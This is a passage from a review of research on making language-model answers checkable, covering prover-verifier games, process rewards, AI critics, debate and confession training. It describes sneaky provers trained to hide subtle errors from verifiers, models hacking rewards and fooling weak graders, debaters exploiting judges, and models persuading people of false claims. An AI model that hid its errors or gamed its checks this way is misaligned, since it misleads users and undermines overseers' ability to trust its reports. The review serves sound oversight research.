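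Whether training produces checkable solutions depends on which commits to a strategy first, the prover (the model) or the verifier (the checker). If the prover does, the verifier can learn to exploit any difference between the messages it sends in true and false cases. Because the prover is rewarded for a yes in both cases, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the particular problem, it has to choose a test that will withstand the prover's best attempt to cheat. Anil and colleagues proved that this version is in equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by changing strategy, exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. They also found that verifiers trained with purely cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

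### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to worked solutions to grade-school math problems with known answers. Their verifier scores how convincing each solution is. Completeness now means a helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Real models can only approximate these properties.

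The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a much smaller one. The prover's prompt assigned it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt instructed the model to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer and not to point it out.

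In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning, assigning it the two roles at random. The sneaky prover would eventually find a kind of wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The researchers added these solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round and restarted both models from their original weights, so the same kind of solution was less likely to fool the verifier again.

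The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes. A later one answers a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's only mistake is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the paint needed from three gallons to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

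### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People then judged solutions from before and after this training, with 45 seconds for each and no scratch paper or calculator. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions from after training. Their judgment suffered most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where users most need to catch mistakes.

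The game, which the researchers call checkability training, avoided most of this damage. With each round, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations. The training therefore roughly preserved the clarity of the starting model's solutions but didn't improve it.

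OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness. This difference is called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. Stopping halfway might have produced a similar compromise without the game, so it is unclear how much the game itself contributed.

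In the main human test, 75 evaluators made 15,983 judgments, and the mistakes in the wrong solutions were the models' own. Each evaluator saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so someone who accepted or rejected everything would have scored 50%. A higher score means that people could tell right solutions from wrong ones to some extent.

However, the paper reports only the overall accuracy of these judgments, so readers can't tell whether checkability training helped people reject wrong solutions, accept right ones, or both. Separate accuracy rates for right and wrong solutions, like those used in the balanced score, would answer this, and the researchers must have had the data to calculate them.

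The way the researchers graded solutions may also have affected the comparison. They asked people to judge the whole solution, but the automatic grader checked only the final answer. If a careful reader rejected a solution that reached the right answer through garbled reasoning, the researchers apparently counted that as an error. Training for correctness alone probably produces more such solutions, so part of the rise in readers' errors could be reasonable objections.

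The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging them as the model's training went on, but this comes from a pilot study that the authors call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions over a month, with a minute for each, and saw those from the earliest rounds first. Practice should have made them better, so the fall in accuracy is consistent with the flaws becoming subtler, but it could also be due to fatigue.

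### How weak the verifier can be

Training proceeded similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between about 1/1000 and 1/60 as much computation as the prover's. When the ratio was 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the prover's solutions became inaccurate and hard to follow. One solution repeats phrases about introducing "useful notations" at length, then gives the product of 3 and 5 as 190.

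A verifier as large as the prover also gave poor results. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures. The human results for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot, although the sample solutions are bad enough to make the conclusion believable.

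If the explanation is right, developers can't keep one small verifier for every later model, because the gap between prover and verifier will eventually become too wide as provers grow. It's also unclear which verifier would best represent a particular user, since a model with 1/1000 of the prover's computing power may detect quite different errors than a nurse or an accountant would. The small verifier worked as a substitute for people on grade-school math, where both could follow every step.

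Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked each verifier with separate provers trained only to be sneaky. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computing power, while attacks on one with 1/1000 kept succeeding until the fifth round. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only three kinds of attack and say there is no simple way to test them all.

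### What the reward pays for a wrong solution

The helpful prover still makes mistakes, and users need those mistakes to be visible. Whether the training encourages this depends on what it pays for a wrong solution. For each problem, the researchers generated a batch of solutions and subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score. Call the result $V'$, so that a positive value means the verifier found the solution more convincing than average. In the main experiment, the helpful prover's reward was

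$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the answer is right and } V' > 0,\\ -V' & \text{if the answer is wrong and } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The table applies this to solutions a little above and a little below average.

| Helpful prover's answer | Verifier's score +0.3 | Verifier's score −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.3 | −1 |

Suppose that, of the two explanations of £96 for the fence, the verifier gives +0.3 to the smooth paragraph that leaves out the number of posts and −0.3 to the version that states the false assumption. The prover then loses 0.3 for the paragraph that hides the error and 1 for the one that exposes it. The reward therefore penalises a visible error more than a moderately well hidden one, unless the hidden one scores above 1, so the prover isn't directly rewarded for making its errors visible.

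In the theoretical version of the reward, the verifier's score $v$ runs from 0 to 1, and a wrong solution earns $-v$. An exposed error with a score of 0.2 would therefore be penalized less than a hidden one with a score of 0.8, which would give the model an incentive to expose its errors. Kirchner and colleagues replaced this rule with a flat penalty for every solution with a below-average score because training worked better when it prioritized being convincing. Their theorem places no requirement on how a helpful prover's mistakes should look, because it describes an ideal prover that is always right.

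The two alternative rewards the researchers tried don't favor visible errors either. One gives every wrong solution from the helpful prover the same penalty of −2, whether or not the verifier noticed the error. With this reward, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in recognizably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the styles instead of the mistakes. The other drops the helpful and sneaky roles and uses the verifier's score as the reward, so a wrong solution is rewarded more the better it hides its error. In the pilot study, people judged solutions from this version no more accurately in later rounds.

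Training could still indirectly make errors easier to see. As the verifier learns from sneaky solutions, it should give lower scores to any style in which errors are easy to hide, such as a long paragraph that skips calculations. Training would then reward the helpful prover for writing in short, explicit steps, and it may keep doing so when it is wrong, which might let a reader find the bad step. This could plausibly explain why people's judgments improved, but testing it would require the missing figures for right and wrong solutions.

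### Letting a second model write the explanation

In the original game, the prover worked out its answer in the same text that the reader saw. A style that suits the reader may not suit solving the problem, so Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and having another rewrite its working to be readable. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions.

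The translator also has two roles. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, while a sneaky one is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The researchers prove that, at equilibrium in the ideal game, the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. A solution can now be checkable even if the solver is sometimes wrong, which is closer to what users need than requiring every answer to be right.

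They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and its translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with only 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. By these figures, translation almost eliminates the legibility tax.

The small loss is unsurprising, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator copied the answer in 99.8% of cases. The 22.3% figure probably also overstates the loss from the ordinary game. Kim and Lee reproduced that game with different models and several changes to the training, and found a far larger loss than Kirchner and colleagues had. They acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could explain some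 of the loss.

They did not test whether people could check the translations, and one of their examples suggests that this might be difficult. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the total as 168, without showing that 42 + 126 = 168. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps but gives the total as 126. Neither shows the addition that would reveal which total is right. Most readers can add 42 and 126 in their heads, but the missing step in a harder problem might not be so simple, and Park and colleagues found that a missing step was the hardest flaw to notice.

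The translator's reward has the same weakness as the prover's reward in the original game. When the solver is wrong, a faithful rewrite with a convincingness score of +0.3 gets a reward of −0.3, while one with a score of −0.3 gets −2. The researchers generated four rewrites at a time and divided their scores by the standard deviation, so no score can be more than about 1.7 above the average. A wrong rewrite that is more convincing than average therefore always gets a higher reward than one that is less convincing than average. The prover could avoid the penalty by finding the right answer, but the translator has to keep the wrong answer and can change only how convincing the rewrite is.

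Dividing the work between two models still seems a sensible way to protect accuracy. Since the translator doesn't have to solve the problem, it could also add a note about a doubtful step. But the present reward doesn't encourage such a note, and the translator is told to follow the solver's reasoning, so it may not correct the solver's misunderstanding of a question.

### Rewarding claims that a program can check

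Developers can also reward the steps themselves, which researchers call process supervision. Usually this requires people or another model to judge each step. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid this by teaching a model to make particular claims in a fixed format, so that a program can find and check them. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

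where the first two terms reward the format and the answer, $r_k$ is the score for one type of claim, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the claims count overall. The weights shift during training towards the claims that the model gets wrong most often.

The researchers tested this mainly in chess, where a strong chess program can check each claim. The model lists several possible moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and picks one. After training on examples of this format, one model picked the move it had rated highest in 98% of positions. Further training that rewarded the quality of its chosen move raised its accuracy from 22% to 54%, but it then picked its highest-rated move only 31% of the time. A player who checked its analysis would therefore have learned little about the move it chose. When the researchers also rewarded correct claims, the model was just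 as accurate and picked its highest-rated move in 98.5% of positions.

They found a similar pattern with a small model on grade-school math.

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic in the steps | Answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the format only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then a reward for the answer | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then a reward for the answer and the claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

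Training for legibility does not lower accuracy here, at least compared with training for the answer alone. The reward also avoids one fault of the prover–verifier game because it depends on whether a claim is true, not on whether it convinces anyone. A wrong solution still gains reward for its true claims and loses reward for its false ones.

But a program can check only what its designers thought to include. The second fence explanation would get full marks on both math checks, because 60 ÷ 5 = 12 and 12 × £8 = £96 are correct and the answer matches the reasoning, but it wrongly assumes that there are as many posts as gaps. Correcting the arithmetic may even mean fewer of the slips that readers notice easily, so that misunderstandings make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the reasoning with programs and, for some of the chess comparisons,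 with model judges, but they did not measure whether the reasoning helped people find mistakes.

The same approach may be more useful to readers when they can see what the claims describe. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, trained small models to give three-part answers to questions about charts. The model names the type of chart, writes out the data as a table, and then shows how it got from the table to the answer. If it misreads a bar, a reader can find the mistake by comparing the table with the chart, without following the calculation.

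The researchers rewarded the model for matching the true chart type and table. For the calculation, they measured how similar its meaning was to that of a reference solution. This is a looser check, since a sentence with one wrong number can still resemble the right sentence. On five of six question sets, the trained model was more accurate than one that answered directly. On a set of irregular charts from real sources, 18% of the numbers in its early steps had no match in the true data, down from 31% before training.

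The tables are less reliable than these results suggest. By the paper's own measure, the trained model's tables were further from the true data than the untrained model's on four of the five datasets with reported figures. A wrong table can still help readers who compare it with the chart, but it will mislead those who trust it. Two model judges rated the trained model's reasoning easier to verify than that of a model trained only on examples, with averages of about 4.4 and 3.2 out of 5. These ratings mostly show that the trained model sets out its claims where a reader could check them.

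### Rewarding what a reader does with the solution

A more direct approach is to let another model use the solution and reward the writer when that model succeeds. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off each solution between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller model finish it. The writer earned 1 point if the smaller model reached the right answer and 0.1 points if the writer's own answer was right, plus a reward for correct formatting. The writer's accuracy on competition problems was 77.0%, compared with 76.2% for a model trained only for correctness and format, so this reward did not reduce accuracy either.

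With these weights, a wrong solution whose opening helps the smaller model earns 1 point, ten times as much as a correct solution whose opening doesn't help. This favors clear early steps, and may sometimes favor errors that the smaller model can repair. But the smaller model is never given the part of the solution after the cutoff, so hiding an error there doesn't lower the reward. Roytburg and colleagues, whose measure of legibility also relies on weaker models finishing solutions, note that this training has not been shown to make reasoning more legible.

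*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) comes a little closer to rewarding error-finding. It describes a model that chooses which image people would prefer and explains its choice. A second, fixed model, the listener, reads the explanation without the final choice. The first model earns 0.5 points for a right choice, plus half of any amount by which the listener's probability for the right image exceeds 0.5. If the first model chooses wrongly but its explanation leads the listener to give the right image a probability of 0.9, it still earns 0.2. So it can be rewarded for an explanation that helps the listener avoid the first model's mistake. It earns nothing from this part of the reward if the explanation persuades the listener of the wrong image.

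The trivia training by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues went further by favoring wrong answers that the listener rejected, but a model could get its wrong answers rejected just by sounding unsure.

The reward in Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, does pay a model for identifying its own errors. The model writes a mathematical proof, then an assessment that lists any problems and gives the proof a score of 1 (sound), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier model scores the same proof, and a further check tests whether the problems listed in the assessment are real. If $s$ is the verifier's score, $s'$ the model's own score, and $m$ the quality of the assessment from 0 to 1, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

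$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

The table gives some examples, assuming that each assessment is otherwise of the highest quality.

| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Minor errors | 0.12 |
| Fatally flawed | Sound | 0 |

A model therefore gets more reward for repairing a flaw in its proof than for admitting it, so the reward doesn't encourage it to leave mistakes in. If it can't find a sound proof, it does best by admitting the flaw. By contrast, the methods that Zhu and colleagues tested kept a wrong answer and rewrote only the explanation.

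The factor $m$ is there because an earlier verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. After the researchers added a check on the reported flaws, the average quality of the verifier's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores remained as accurate. These quality figures come from another model, which learned from examples graded by experts.

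Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues report that after training, it typically identified the real problems in its proofs of competition questions it had not fully solved. The model also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is good evidence that developers can reward a model for admitting errors and still get strong results. But the training did not reward the model for making the proof itself easy to check. Readers rely on the model's assessment of its proof for help, and those who can't follow the proof have to take that assessment on trust.

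The rewards in these later studies come from programs or models, whose mistakes may differ from a person's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verification either uses it for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. The paper instead models a person who may err while reviewing a finished answer. That person might reject a sound proof because the model's assessment lists a trivial gap, or accept a flawed one because the assessment found nothing wrong. An experiment could measure both errors by showing human readers sound and flawed proofs from the same model, with and without its assessment, and recording which they accept.

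## Can a model be trained to point out the flaws in an answer?

The self-assessments that DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write are a kind of critique, a text that tells the reader which parts of an answer to doubt and why, without changing the answer or its explanation. Researchers have also trained models to criticize answers for human readers and to argue against each other in front of them. With all of these methods, a model can miss a real flaw or make one up.

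### Helping people find planted flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. The models learned to write critiques by imitating examples that people wrote. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

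The researchers then asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had planted and recorded. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a margin of about 5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Planted flaws were necessary because people who see a list of criticisms may simply agree with more of them. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and accepted 71% of those from people who had help and 73% of those from people who did not. So the help didn't make people noticeably less careful about which criticisms they used.

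This is good evidence about flawed summaries but little evidence about sound ones. The model always wrote critiques, even of perfect summaries. People found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries when they had help and 54% when they didn't. Nobody had an answer key for these summaries, so some of the increase could be false alarms.

### Finding more flaws and inventing them

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

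Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers used the overall ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

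CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Someone had already caught all of those bugs, so they were probably easier to find than the ones people miss.

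Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of places in the code that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ controls how much length counts. A higher $\lambda$ gives a more thorough critique with more false claims.

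The best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed bug could do. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic reports bugs in 10 of these and in 4 sound programs, while a thorough critic reports bugs in 16 and in 32 sound programs. The thorough critic finds six more bugs, but the reader has to investigate 48 reports instead of 14. The extra work may be worthwhile for software that runs a hospital, but not for a script that somebody will use once.

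McAleese and colleagues also let contractors start from CriticGPT's comments and delete, edit or add to them. These reviews were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews. But they contained more of these than the contractors' unaided reviews, so some false criticism apparently got past experienced programmers.

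In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. This suggests that critics can find errors that raters miss. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had faulted, and seeing the critique may have influenced the second rater.

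### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without writing down what the flaw is. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated the probability that each answer had a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the other, the model criticized both answers. A person, or a program in the case of puzzles, judged which critique revealed less serious problems, and the researchers kept that answer.

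If the probabilities pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has useful information that its critiques leave out. This happened for summaries and a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about the same in larger models as in smaller ones, so making models more capable did not seem to close it.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might have recognized the style of a writer whose summaries tended to be poor, without identifying a specific flaw. It could then warn the reader about the summary but not point out an error. If the model had detected a particular error, better training might get it to state the error. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. The models also learned only by imitating people, so the gap may be different in current assistants.

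### Two models arguing in front of a judge

A reader who sees only a critique may not realize that its main objection is invented. Debate lets the model being criticized reply. In the version that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Training rewards each model for winning. Irving and his colleagues hoped that the model with the right answer would have an advantage, because a lie should be easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

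Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges in this setting became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they agreed more often with more persuasive advisers and so became less accurate. Debate has an obvious benefit when the judge cannot see the text, because a debater can use it to expose a false claim.

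Two more recent studies used human judges to compare debate with a single adviser on factual claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each person judged only one. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after people read the arguments.

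| Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better in both studies, but the second result is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the adviser group. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, which is few enough that the difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

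The first study is more convincing because it had 448 sessions of each kind. Among people with mainstream views, a single adviser turned a right judgment into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. Among people with skeptical views, final accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree between debate and a single adviser.

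### When a single adviser is good enough

In both studies, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A current assistant is right much more than half the time on most questions, and it normally argues for the answer it considers most likely.

The detailed figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. People ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right a share $p$ of the time, and these rates stay the same, people's accuracy will be

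$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p).$$

People's accuracy would match the 70% achieved with debate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would be about 79% accurate, but they would do better by accepting all its advice. The rates would probably change if people knew how reliable the adviser was, so these estimates are rough.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case. The researchers told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, and gave each person four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

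People who read both arguments were 73% accurate and the others were 69% accurate, which was not a reliable difference. Neither group was more accurate than the model itself, which scored 75%. The arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, but those were only a quarter of the total. Neither side could answer the other, so this was not a full debate.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a larger benefit in a study of people reporting illegal online content. The study compared conventional explanations with evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option. When the AI was wrong, people chose the correct legal provision 28 percentage points more often with evaluative AI. So seeing more than one side seems most useful when an answer has a substantial chance of being wrong. If the assistant is nearly always right, users would have to read many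 arguments for each mistake they caught.

Other evidence casts some doubt on the idea that the truth is easier to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of true or false claims in conversation. When people were initially unsure, the models were about equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims were less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. In a debate, an opponent could expose a model's errors, but it couldn't rely on the false claim sounding weak.

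Debate can also be used to train models, which requires so many judgments that developers usually need a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other model judges did not clearly benefit.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a format closer to an ordinary assistant's work. One model writes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues say this is the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. But they also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge, so adding an opponent does not fully prevent reward hacking.

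### A report rewarded only for honesty

Training an assistant to criticize its own answers is difficult if admitting a fault lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. After answering, the model is instructed to write a report, called a confession. The report lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did each thing, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

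In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet this requirement. A reader could find the error by counting words, but would be less likely to try after seeing the labels.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just of those that broke instructions. If so, and if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of those violations.

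*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might learn to cheat in its answer but not in its confession, a report on that answer. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, the trick earns more reward on average. A dishonest confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling its grader. But an honest confession should succeed more often, because a model that used a trick can show exactly what it did, which makes the confession easy to write and verify.

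An experiment supports this argument. In the word-counting task, the researchers used the same weak grader for the model's answers and its confessions. As training went on, the model learned to fool the grader in its answers, but it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

### Known shortcuts and sincere mistakes

Confessions work best when the model has information about what it did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all the failures that confessions missed came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognize its mistake. This is a serious limitation for users, since many of an assistant's errors are sincere. If an assistant wrongly believes that a straight fence has as many posts as gaps, it can honestly report that it calculated the farmer's bill correctly.

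The list of uncertainties could still help in such a case, because an assistant that was unsure how to count the end posts could say so there, even if it did not know its answer was wrong. The list is the part of the report closest to the second fence explanation, but the published tests measure whether the model admits bad behavior, not whether the doubts it lists help people find errors.

A clean report is also much harder to verify than an admission, because the grader has to examine the whole answer for faults instead of checking one trick the model says it used. A model might also learn to admit a small fault and leave out a larger one that the grader would miss. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a model may answer the report's questions honestly without revealing something nobody thought to ask about.

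Their follow-up compared confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed a requirement. When it had behaved well, training changed little, because the model already rarely confessed to things it had not done. Other models may be more prone to false confessions, which resemble invented bugs except that the model is criticizing itself. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model admitted to four traits that it had not been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

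*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models more directly to admit factual errors. The models learned to reply honestly from 770 conversations the researchers had written, in which an assistant gives a right or wrong answer to a school-level question and the user asks whether it was true. But the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and a model may well know the right answer to an easy question. Noticing an error that comes from its own misunderstanding is quite different.

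Asking for a report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied reports that a prompt requested alongside the main answer, without special training. These reports mostly repeated the answer, so they would add little if the answer left out a failure.

Developers also cannot rely on a model to keep admitting its failures if they reward only correct answers. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first taught a small model to admit when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained that model 20 separate times with the same procedure, rewarding only success on the puzzles. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share fell only slightly, from 68% to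 63%, but the results varied so much that a developer who trained the model once could easily get a misleading impression of the method.

Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior on failed puzzles. The penalty made the small models somewhat worse at the task and larger ones slightly better. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this trade-off by training a separate set of weights to write the report and switching them off while the model answers. Developers can then make the report as cautious as they like without changing the answer, but it could still miss honest mistakes or report ones that don't exist.

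### Whether a critique can win unearned trust

A self-critique might make a wrong answer more convincing. A user who reads that an assistant checked every step, or sees it admit minor faults, may assume it would have mentioned any serious ones. None of the confession studies tested this with users.

An AI review can look thorough and still miss an important problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference. Of the organizers and senior reviewers who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

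Readers don't reliably correct a review's mistakes either. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they rarely changed their own ratings, so studies need to measure whether people accept an AI's criticism separately from whether they act on it.

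A critique may also make its readers think alike. In a test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored people's judgments, but four ratings of one paper are too few to establish this.

To test for unearned trust, researchers could show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the assistant's report on them. They would need to look especially at wrong answers whose report misses the real error. Some extra trust is reasonable when the assistant reports no serious problem. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and the assistant reports a serious problem in 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. Of the 80 answers with no serious problem reported, 72 are right,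 so a reader's confidence in them should rise from 80% to 90%. If readers are 97% confident in these answers, the extra 7 points are unearned.

Another group could see equally polished reports that the assistant wrote without examining the answer. If these raised people's confidence as much as the real reports did, people would be responding to the appearance of self-criticism, and developers would have little reason to show such reports to users who can't check them.

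## What do developers ask of their assistants, and how do people use them?

Developers decide whether users see an assistant's self-critique, its stated doubts or a layout that lets them check its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their assistants should behave. Both companies ask for honesty and some indication of uncertainty, but neither document has a general rule that an explanation should help the reader find its weakest step.

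### What the published guidelines ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and gives short examples of good and bad replies. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. The table compares the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised, with the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*.

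| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | State it when it would or should affect what the user does, normally in words and not percentages | Express neither more nor less confidence than Claude has |
| Reasoning | Answer first, then give a rationale and the alternatives considered, where appropriate | Visible reasoning should reflect what really drives the answer |
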